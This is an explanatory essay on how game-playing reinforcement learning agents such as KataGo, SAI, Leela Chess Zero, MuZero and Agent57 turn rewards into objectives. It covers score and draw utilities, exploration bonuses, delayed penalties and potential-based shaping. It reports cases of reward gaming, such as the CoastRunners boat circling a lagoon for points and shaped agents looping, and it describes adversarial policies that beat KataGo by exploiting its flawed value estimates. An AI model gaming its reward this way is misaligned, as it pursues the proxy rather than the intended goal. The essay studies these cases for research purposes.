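The first term is the usual win-or-lose reward. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctangent curve is steepest at $x_0$ and flattens on both sides, so the score term stays between $-c_{\text{score}}$ and $+c_{\text{score}}$. Wu set $c_{\text{score}}$ to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and to 0.4 after that.

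On a full-size board, when KataGo's expected winning margin is 10 points, two more points add about 0.027 to its utility. This is enough to separate two moves that are both certain to win, but it justifies at most about a 1.2% risk of losing narrowly. In the two-move example, with $x_0$ at 0.5, the safe move has a utility of about 0.90 and the risky one about −0.17.

The curve is flat far from its centre, so where it is centred affects how much extra points are worth. If it were centred at zero, the difference between winning by 48 and winning by 50 would be worth only about 0.0035, and KataGo might again give points away in a very one-sided game. Moving the centre to the expected margin raises that difference to 0.027. With this change, KataGo also plays to save points when it is losing badly.

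KataGo's network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final margin. To calculate the score term, the program averages the curve over a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. He didn't train a version without it, so its effect on playing strength is unknown. KataGo as a whole became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation, but the two systems differed in many ways.

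### SAI's imaginary bonus points

SAI leaves winning as the only thing that counts and changes the question the search asks. It estimates the chance that the player to move would win after receiving $x$ extra points:

$$\rho_s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_s(\alpha_s + k_s + x)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. $\alpha_s$ is the expected difference in points on the board in position $s$, and $k_s$ is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The network predicts $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ instead of AlphaZero's single value. A large $\beta_s$ makes the curve steep, which means the final margin is nearly settled.

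The curve shows why a program that maximizes only its win rate gives away points when it is ahead. Suppose a player leads by 10 points after komi and $\beta_s$ is 1. Its chance of winning is 0.99995, and a move that wastes 2 points lowers this only to 0.99966. Small errors in the network can easily hide that difference. If the player instead evaluates both positions as if it had 10 fewer points, the chances become 0.5 and 0.12, and the wasteful move is easy to detect.

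SAI's search can therefore average the winning chance over a range of imaginary penalties or bonuses:

$$\nu(r) = \frac{1}{x_\lambda - x_\mu} \int_{x_\mu}^{x_\lambda} \rho_r(u)\, du$$

where $r$ is a position in the search tree. The settings $\lambda$ and $\mu$, both between 0 and 1, fix the ends of the range. A setting of 0 means the real score, while 1 means the adjustment that would make the game even. When both are 0, SAI plays for the win alone. When both are 1, it treats every position as balanced and tries to grab every point. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, the two moves in the example get values of 0.93 and 0.79.

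Learning the curve is harder than learning one winning chance, because each game shows only who won at one komi. After some games, SAI's training program therefore returned to an uneven position, changed the komi to make it roughly fair, and played on from there. The 2018 paper used this method on a 7×7 board. In a second *SAI* paper, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) extended it to 9×9 and noted that the 7×7 networks hadn't learned accurate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without it.

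In the 9×9 tests, when strong networks played against themselves, greedier settings raised White's average winning margin by up to 7.6 points, from about 10, but White won fewer games. Against a much weaker network, which rarely took advantage of the added risk, the most greedy setting raised the margin from 7.5 points to about 31, and White still won almost as many games.

Morandin and colleagues limited the drop in win rate by using the greedy settings only when SAI's estimated chance of winning was above 50% or 70%. Playing Black against itself, SAI won 30.0% of its games with the ordinary setting and at least 26.8% with these thresholds. One version with the 70% threshold raised the average winning margin by 5.9 points, from a starting point of 11.1.

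SAI could also win after giving its opponent a head start. Its strong networks beat the weak network in 97% of even games and in 64% of games where the weak network received 6 extra points. But high values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ seemed to make the networks worse during self-play training, so the team mostly kept them at or near 0. SAI was therefore trained mainly to win, and it played for larger margins mostly after training.

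### Ranking outcomes without pricing them

With both KataGo and SAI, someone has to decide how much a point is worth compared with a win. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid this decision by asking the designer only to rank the possible outcomes, for example from the fastest win to the fastest loss. The reward for an outcome is $2f - 1$, where $f$ is the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for that player. A result better than 80% of recent games earns a reward of 0.6, and this reward falls as the program improves and such results become more common.

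Because the reward for an outcome keeps changing, the network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss rather than the reward itself. It also predicts how many moves would remain before a win or a loss. The program converts these predictions into a value using the latest rewards, so the designers can change the reward without discarding what the network has learned about how games end.

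The test was a small game with two kings on a 3×9 board. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite edge. When trained on wins and losses alone, the program went through a long phase of making moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win, until the game hit its length limit and counted as a draw. Even at the end of training, it didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. A program with a hand-written bonus for speed soon learned to play perfectly. The ranking method started more slowly because it had no past games to compare with at first, then also learned quickly.

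But a ranking alone doesn't determine how much risk to take, and the method settles this slightly arbitrarily. If 40% of a player's recent games were losses, the slowest win has an $f$ of 0.4, barely above the slowest loss, while the fastest win is close to 1. A gamble that leads half the time to the fastest win and half the time to a slow loss averages about 0.7, so the program would choose it over a guaranteed slow win. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus that widens the gap between wins and losses, but someone has to choose its size. Their test game has no chance events, and perfect play from every starting position leads to a definite result, so it is a fairly weak test of how the method handles risk.

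### What a draw hides in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, but it has draws, which AlphaZero values halfway between a win and a loss. Its single value therefore can't distinguish a likely draw from a position that either side might win. In sample output from Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a position has a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, so its value is $0.395 - 0.281 = 0.114$. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss has the same value.

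Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that volunteers train using AlphaZero's method. All its networks since July 2019 have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as Braun's program does. Its developers illustrate the difference with two drawn games from a computer chess championship. In one, Stockfish rated the position exactly equal from move 22, but Leela gave both sides solid winning chances until about move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

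The new output doesn't by itself change how Leela plays. If the search still subtracts the chance of losing from the chance of winning, it treats the sharp position and the quiet one alike. To change the objective, someone has to give draws a different value:

$$v = W + d \cdot D - L$$

where $W$, $D$ and $L$ are the three probabilities and $d$ is the draw score. Ordinary chess has $d = 0$. If White sets it to −0.5, the sharp position is worth about −0.05 and the quiet one −0.33, so White should choose the sharp one. In Armageddon chess, a format in which a draw counts as a win for Black, $d$ is −1 from White's point of view.

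Leela has had an adjustable draw score since March 2020. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, the setting worked less well than the developers had hoped. It had little effect on which openings Leela chose, and Leela did poorly in Armageddon games because White rarely beats another strong engine from the starting position.

Leela learns from self-play, so its values are estimates for games against an opponent of its own strength. They may differ little between a dull position and a difficult one that a weaker opponent would probably mishandle. Version 0.30, from 2023, can adjust the win, draw and loss probabilities for the strength of both players. Adjusting for a difference in strength is called contempt. In tests, contempt let Leela play reasonably when it started as much as a rook and a knight down, although Leela still played badly when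 it started without one of its bishops.

This adjustment changes the objective after training by altering the values, but the policy output still favors moves suited to ordinary games. The developers therefore recommend searching at least 10,000 positions before relying on the result, so that the search has time to overcome the old policy.

### The tablebase wins of 2018

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming perfect play. In August 2018, Leela Chess Zero gained partial access to one, and its play in some endgames became very strange.

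Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* describes a typical case. With seven pieces left on the board, Leela had a 99% chance of winning and could give away material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won. The search counted this as a 100% chance, so Leela chose it. But this version of Leela could consult the tablebase only for positions immediately after a capture or a pawn move. Between those moves it had to play without the tablebase, and the new position was sometimes so difficult that it drew or even lost.

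The search was comparing two different kinds of value. The 99% was an estimate of how often Leela would win with its own play, while the 100% was the value under perfect play from then on. If Leela could win the six-piece position only 70% of the time, the search should have compared 99% with 70%. A win-or-lose label could not represent this difference, because it gave an easy win and an extremely difficult one the same number.

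On average, the tablebase still made Leela stronger. Leela did not yet use a second set of tables that gives the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which would have helped it make progress. The developers had written the code to use these tables but hadn't yet tested it.

In April 2020, Leela also gained a moves-left output, which predicts how much longer the game will last. Once a position looks sufficiently decided, the search can use this prediction to favor shorter wins and longer losses. This breaks ties between moves with nearly the same win-or-lose value, much as the score term does in KataGo.

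Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested a later version of Leela, which had the moves-left output, on endgames with three or four pieces. A strong network with 400 simulations per move made no mistakes with three pieces. With a king and queen against a king and rook, it made 46 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions. The study counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, so a move that kept the win but made no progress counted as correct. Haque and colleagues didn't determine how often such delays would run into the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. They also didn't measure how much the moves-left output adds to Leela's strength.

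### Predictions that leave the goal alone

KataGo's score term and Leela's draw score change what the search maximizes. Researchers can also train a network to predict auxiliary targets, which the search never uses, because learning to predict them improves the network's other outputs.

KataGo's network predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. The search gives no extra reward for owning a particular point. But if KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result shows only that the network's evaluation was wrong somewhere, whereas the ownership target shows that the error was in that corner. Wu suggests that, in general, learning to predict the smaller events that make up an outcome is likely to help.

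In training runs of about two days, removing the ownership and score targets lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,139. The full version reached the lower rating with about 61% of the computation. Wu also removed five other changes one at a time, and none had a larger effect. But KataGo's search also needs the score prediction to calculate the score term. Wu doesn't explain how the search handled that term in the run without score targets, so some of the drop in rating may have come from the search.

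Another of KataGo's auxiliary targets, the opponent's next move, gives cleaner evidence because the search never uses the network's prediction of it. Removing this target lowered the rating from 1,329 to 1,255, so an extra target can make a program stronger even when the objective stays the same.

Extra prediction targets can also make training less efficient. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's author, posting as lightvector, considered adding a target for how far a position is from even, a quantity close to the one SAI learns. Some users wanted a figure they could read as points. He expected the new target to reduce the efficiency of self-play training by several percent.

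## What goes wrong when points serve as the reward?

MuZero's record averages in Atari hide some complete failures, because an enormous score in one game can make up for a zero in another. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, recalculated the averages after capping every score at the human tester's level. On this measure MuZero got 89.9%, less than R2D2's 94.3%. It fell short of the human in six of the 57 games, which Schrittwieser and colleagues list with these scores:

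| Game | Random play | Human | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, points are so rare that the agent hardly ever finds any by chance. In Skiing, the penalty for a mistake arrives long after the mistake. Even when points are frequent and immediate, an agent may earn them by doing something its designers didn't want.

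### Points too rare to find

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps, looking for keys and treasure. Badia and colleagues note that such games may require hundreds of actions before the first positive reward.

MuZero has no special way of looking for that first reward. It picks actions at random in proportion to the search's visit counts, and it reduces the randomness in the second half of training. Until it scores, every reward in its records is 0, so the reward and value outputs learn to predict 0. These predictions can be accurate, but they don't help the search distinguish between actions, as in a decided game of Go, so the policy learns only to copy itself.

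More play doesn't necessarily help. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, so random play would produce one particular sequence of ten actions about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. MuZero's 20 billion frames contain only 5 billion decisions. In a real game, the odds are improved because many different sequences reach the first key, but those sequences are also much longer than ten actions.

AlphaZero doesn't face this problem, because every game it plays ends with a result. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) argues that self-play also keeps new strategies within the agent's reach, and that exploration is much harder without it.

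### Paying the agent to explore

The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent then trains on

$$r_t = r_t^e + \beta\, r_t^i,$$

where $r_t^e$ is the game's own reward, $r_t^i$ is the bonus and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Never Give Up (NGU), an earlier DeepMind program, pays for two sorts of novelty: screens unlike those seen so far in the current episode, and screens unlike those seen in the whole of training. For the second it uses random network distillation (RND). One network learns to predict the output of another network, whose weights are random and never change. The prediction error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so it serves as a rough measure of novelty.

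A bonus can also change which policy is best. Badia's team shows this with a 15×15 room that contains one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the best policy for points alone is to walk straight to it. With a large enough bonus, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares. NGU trained one network to follow both policies, and the network became worse at fetching the coin as the bonus grew.

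Agent57, which is built on NGU, uses separate networks to predict future points and future bonuses. It learns 32 policies, each with its own $\beta$ (from 0 to 0.3) and its own discount (from 0.99 to 0.9999). At the start of each episode, a simple learning rule chooses one based on their recent undiscounted game scores. Agent57 therefore uses the bonus to explore but chooses its final policy by points. It scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge, 2,624 in Venture and 18,756 in Pitfall!, all well above the human tester.

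### Penalties that come too late

In Skiing, the reward carries plenty of information but arrives very late. The player must ski downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. According to Badia and colleagues, the reward comes only at the end and is proportional to the total time. The best possible score is −3,272. If the score counts hundredths of a second, as its size suggests, the best run lasts about 33 seconds, or some 490 of the agent's decisions.

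MuZero's discount of 0.997 leaves a reward 1,000 steps away with about 5% of its weight ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). Small differences in the discount matter a great deal:

| Delay in steps | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.997 | Discount 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 22% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% | 90% |

Discounting a penalty given at the end of a run weakens the signal and can also make a slow run look better than a fast one. A run of 1,000 decisions takes twice as long as a run of 500, so its penalty is twice as large. But with a discount of 0.997 per decision, the weight of the penalty falls from 22% for the faster run to 5% for the slower one, so the slower run's discounted penalty is less than half the faster run's. With a discount of 0.9999, it is nearly twice as large, as it should be.

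This may be why MuZero did worse than random play. R2D2, which used the same discount, got almost the same score, −30,022. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes the game as one where only the penalties for missed gates arrive at the end. Even in that case, an agent can reduce their discounted weight by finishing later.

The delay also makes the value hard to learn. MuZero's value target combines ten real rewards with an estimate of what follows, so a penalty 490 decisions into the run can affect the value at the start only through a chain of about 49 estimates. The search can't make up for this, because MuZero trains its model to predict only five steps ahead.

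Agent57 overcame the delay mainly with its higher discounts. It scored −4,203 in Skiing, slightly better than the human tester's −4,337, though its scores varied between training runs by more than that margin. It passed the human level in 51 games within the first 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, the last of the 57. With a discount close to 1, the return depends on everything in the rest of the episode, so it varies more and the agent needs more data to estimate its average.

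Simply using a high discount everywhere doesn't work. Badia's team trained a version of R2D2 with a fixed discount of 0.9999. It scored −4,596 in Skiing, compared with −10,784 for a version with the normal discount, but its score in Solaris was only 14,815, compared with 52,501. (The paper's text says that the high discount beat the human in Skiing, but its own table puts the score slightly below.)

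Other versions of these programs help to separate the effects of rarity and delay:

| Program | Novelty bonus | Adaptive discount | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 with adaptive discount | no | yes | 3,000 | 0 | −3,851 |
| NGU with separate networks | yes | no | 11,540 | 15,195 | −19,818 |
| Agent57 | yes | yes | 9,352 | 18,756 | −4,203 |

Without a bonus, R2D2 did very well in Skiing but never scored in Pitfall!, while NGU explored successfully but scored worse than random play in Skiing. The smaller differences mean little, because the averages come from three runs per program, or six for Agent57, and scores in the exploration games varied widely. Still, exploration clearly doesn't solve the problem of delay, nor does a longer horizon help an agent find points it has never reached.

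*Synthetic Returns* takes a different approach to delay. Its program learns to predict each reward from the states that came before it:

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t) \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k)$$

Here $b$ is the part of the reward that the current state explains, $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state, and $g$ controls how much those contributions count now. Suppose missing a gate at decision 100 adds 500 to the final penalty. Once the program has learned this, it can give the agent a penalty at decision 100, while the mistake is still recent. The version that worked best in Skiing trained only on these learned credits, without the game's own rewards, and solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps.

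### The boat that never finished

Most people who play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the game. They had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark.

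The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

The mistake was treating points as a measure of how well the agent raced. A better exploration bonus or a higher discount would not have fixed this, because the agent was already good at getting points. Perfect predictions of reward and value would have led it to the lagoon sooner. Montezuma's Revenge contains a similar trap, a bug that allows an endless loop of rewards. Mhammedi and Cohan report that this loop can hold an agent in place.

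OpenAI suggests several remedies, such as training the agent to imitate human players or having people judge its behaviour. An agent could also learn from many racing games what such games usually reward. But if driving off the road carried only a small penalty in those games, the agent might treat it as harmless where it is dangerous.

In CoastRunners the researchers used a proxy that the game already had, but designers also create proxies deliberately. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that matches the true goal exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is often one the agent receives only rarely, so experts replace it with a more frequent reward that they adjust by trial and error.

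In Skiing, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate, to give the agent earlier feedback. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a second reward, for speed.

An older example is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received extra reward for progress towards the goal, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

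### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is safe from such loops. The designer first gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a bonus of

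$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Adding this bonus to the original reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

In a simple example, a boat races through three positions, A, B and C, in that order. From C, it can either finish and earn 50, or return to A and go round again. The discount is 0.9. A boat that starts at A and finishes as soon as possible has a return of $0.81 \times 50 = 40.5$, and one that circles forever has a return of 0.

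Suppose a designer adds 10 points each time the boat reaches B or C. The boat that finishes gets $10 + 9 + 40.5 = 59.5$. The boat that circles gets $10 + 9 = 19$ on its first lap, and each later lap is worth 0.729 times the one before. Its total is $19 / (1 - 0.729) \approx 70.1$, so circling is now the better policy.

A potential-based bonus avoids this. Let the potentials be 0 at A, 10 at B, 20 at C and 0 at the finish. The bonuses on one lap are:

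- A to B: $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$
- B to C: $0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$
- C to A: $0.9 \times 0 - 20 = -20$

The discounted sum of these bonuses is $9 + 0.9 \times 8 - 0.81 \times 20 = 0$. Going from C to A cancels the bonuses the boat received on the way to C. Going from C to the finish also gives a bonus of $-20$, so the discounted sum on that route is 0 as well.

| Reward | Finish | Circle forever |
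|---|---|---|
| 50 for finishing | 40.5 | 0 |
| The same, plus 10 at B and C | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| The same as the first, plus potential-based bonuses | 40.5 | 0 |

The cancellation works for any route. When we add up the discounted bonuses, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

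The first term disappears if the final state has a potential of 0, or if the task goes on forever with a discount below 1 and bounded potentials. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. They lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. A boat that waits at C gets $0.9 \times 20 - 20 = -2$ per step, whereas the skier between the flags could collect its bonus again and again.

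*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary in general. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is always safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes that preserve optimal policies. NGU's novelty bonus doesn't have the potential-based form, so the theorem doesn't rule out distortions like the one in the room with the coin.

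A potential is in effect a first guess at the value. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonuses but starts with action values set from the potential. The best guess is the optimal value, which on the racecourse is 40.5 at A, 45 at B and 50 at C. With these potentials, every correct move has a total reward of 0, and turning back from C has a total reward of $0.9 \times 40.5 - 50 = -13.55$, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew the optimal values would hardly need to train the agent, and a bad guess can slow training.

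DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of shaping that isn't potential-based. This fits if the real reward is for finishing and the targets add to it, but in OpenAI's experiment the targets were the reward. The theorem says that potential-based bonuses preserve the best policy for the original reward, so adding them to the score would have left the lagoon just as attractive. They could have helped only if someone had first specified a reward for winning the race.

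### The hard exploration games in 2025 and 2026

Agent57 beat the human tester in every game, but it used 256 copies of the game running in parallel and up to 90 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that needs much less play. MEME scored more in Bowling after 200 million frames than Agent57 did after 90 billion, but in Alien it was still far behind Agent57 after a billion frames.

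Exploration bonuses remain unreliable. If the bonus depends on prediction error, an agent can get stuck watching a source of random noise, because it can never predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents a method that rewards learning progress instead, and reports that most bonus methods still score nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Its method reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Its version of NGU scored nothing in 50 million steps, but DeepMind's programs trained for vastly more steps than that.

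Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google Research, explore with random actions instead of a trained policy. Their method runs a group of copies of the game for 3 to 20 steps at a time, then picks the surviving copy with the most points, using RND's prediction error to break ties, and restarts the failed copies from there. Losing a life can count as failure. A second stage trains a policy on the successful routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards. The paper reports the best results so far, by a wide margin, in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge, and says exploration took about a tenth of the usual amount of play. But the search has to save and restore the game, which MuZero's training didn't do and which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

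Other researchers still supply game-specific information. For Montezuma's Revenge, *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the level, room, keys and player's position from the game's memory.

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, avoid both saved games and hand-picked features. Their program, Wayfarer, learns features of the screen that change slowly as it plays, such as those that distinguish one region of a maze from another. For each feature $u$, it trains one skill to increase the feature and another to decrease it. The reward for the first is

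$$u(x_{t+n}) - u(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the screen at step $t$. Like a potential-based bonus without the discount, this cancels around a loop, so a skill can't profit from going in circles. To keep a skill from earning credit for something like a countdown clock, Wayfarer learns the features from parts of the screen that its actions affect.

A separate network chooses between single actions and whole skills, and it trains only on the game's points. The skills therefore help Wayfarer reach distant rewards without changing what counts as a good score. Lintunen and Machado report that, on ten difficult games, Wayfarer had the best results among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. That comparison leaves out Agent57, which plays many games in parallel, and Mhammedi and Cohan's search.

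## Does such an agent pursue reward, or its own estimate of value?

AlphaZero and MuZero can't look up future rewards when they search. They compare moves by an average calculated for each one, and most of the numbers in those averages usually come from the network. This complicates the natural idea that they pursue reward in the same way as the boat in CoastRunners, which circled its lagoon because circling earned the most points.

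### The number that the search compares

After $N$ simulations through a move, AlphaZero's average for that move is

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\;\sum_{\text{unfinished}} v \;+\; \sum_{\text{finished}} z\;\right]$$

where $v$ is the network's value for an unfinished position and $z$ is the result of a finished game, both from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. In the opening of a chess game, 800 simulations come nowhere near the end, so the second sum is empty and the search maximises the network's estimate alone. A few moves from checkmate, true results can make up most of the average.

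Suppose 100 simulations have gone through a move. Ninety stopped at positions that the network values at 0.9, and ten reached a forced checkmate against the player. The average is $(81 - 10)/100 = 0.71$, although the move loses. As the search continues, it chooses the opponent's replies that lead to the checkmate more and more often. After 900 more simulations that all end there, the average is −0.83.

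MuZero's search has no such source of correction:

| Program | Rewards along the way | Unfinished positions | Finished games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | zero, by the rules | network's value | result from the rules |
| MuZero | network's prediction | network's value | network's value |

Real rewards affect MuZero's choices only through training.

### Turner's argument and Gwern's reply

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. On his account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it during training. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns to recognise rubbish and carry it there. If it later comes across the button that delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*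 makes the narrower claim that a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise its reward function.

The essay dealt mainly with model-free agents, but Turner holds that its point also applies to AlphaZero. He argues that a search over a learned evaluator's values may optimise something that used to accompany reward, such as capturing pieces. He accepts that an agent would be optimising reward if most of its strength came from searching directly on true rewards, but he doesn't count AlphaZero as such an agent because it was still extremely good without search.

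Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replies that the network is only a cache. It stores approximate answers so the search doesn't have to recompute them, and storing a function's answers doesn't change the function. When a stored value is wrong, a deeper search overrides it with results from further down the tree, and training then corrects the network. If the search ran long enough, every line of play would end in a finished game scored by the rules.

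Gwern also points out that these programs give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, which is good evidence that they pursue winning rather than material. We can't use this behavior to determine whether they pursue true results or learned values, because the value network was trained on wins and losses, so its estimates don't depend on the margin of victory either.

Turner's point about strength without search isn't decisive either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,740 on a list where the best human has 3,845. With 512 simulations per move, it gains about 1,760 points. The estimate assumes that ratings predict results against any opponent, which the same paper shows can fail badly. Search therefore supplies much of KataGo's strength, but it does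 so by running the network hundreds of times instead of once. For most of a game the simulations end in unfinished positions, so an agent can depend heavily on search and still rarely encounter a true result.

### How fast the search converges

Gwern's claim about unlimited search is correct for a finite game when the search uses the true rules. An untried move's exploration bonus keeps growing, so the search eventually tries every move. Wang and colleagues agree that a program with infinite search would never make a mistake, but add that this much search is computationally impossible.

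The delay can be very long even in a simple case. KataGo, like Braun's program, starts an untried move somewhat below the value of the position it comes from. Suppose a player has two moves. The network gives the obvious one a prior of 0.999 and a value of −0.9. The other wins by force but has a prior of only 0.001. If the untried move starts at −1.1 and the exploration constant is 1.25, the search first tries it when

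$$-1.1 + 1.25 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{n} \;>\; -0.9 + 1.25 \times 0.999 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n},$$

which takes about 27,600 simulations through that position. If the network then fails to recognise the new position as winning and values it at −0.9 as well, only about one simulation in a thousand will follow that line. Should the win depend on a second move that is just as unlikely, finding it would take roughly 28 million simulations. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how each overlooked move multiplies the search required.

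In MuZero, a longer search converges on the best plan in the learned model, which may not be the best plan in the real environment. If the model is wrong about a reward, more simulations will only make the search settle more firmly on the wrong plan. Gwern's argument therefore holds for MuZero only if training makes the model accurate wherever the search might go. Turner objects to such arguments on the grounds that convergence theorems apply to agents that keep trying every action, and no real-world agent explores that thoroughly.

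### The attack that made KataGo pass

If a program's play follows a learned value, an opponent should be able to beat it by steering the game into positions where that value is badly wrong. Wang's team trained adversary programs to do this to KataGo.

An adversary learns much as AlphaZero does, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on its own moves. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it draws the reply from KataGo's policy output instead of its own. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read the network's weights. It starts from a random network and plays early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

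Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead (certain to be captured if play continued) and remove them before counting. These games used automatic scoring, which removed stones only from areas that the other player had made completely secure. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost most of its points because those stones were still on the board.

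Wang's team had switched off KataGo's optional features for playing humans, and KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any other set, which is evidence against some people's suspicion that it had simply followed human custom. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its final move it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average it expected to win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the adversary's win rate almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate such positions.

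A small search of 32 simulations per move was enough to protect KataGo from the attack. With 8 simulations, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% when it modelled KataGo's search exactly. Search probably helps because the true result is only two moves away. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes, the game ends and the rules determine the score. This is the kind of correction that Gwern describes.

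### The attack that survives search

Next, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version. The patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the only move that doesn't lose stones. The team then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

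This adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It otherwise plays poorly, ranking as a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot.

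KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Wang's team also tested positions in which changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This barely affects the score and doesn't change the best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions completely differently. Their value output seems to rely on a way of judging groups that works for the shapes common in self-play but fails for rings.

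More search helped much less than it had against the first attack:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

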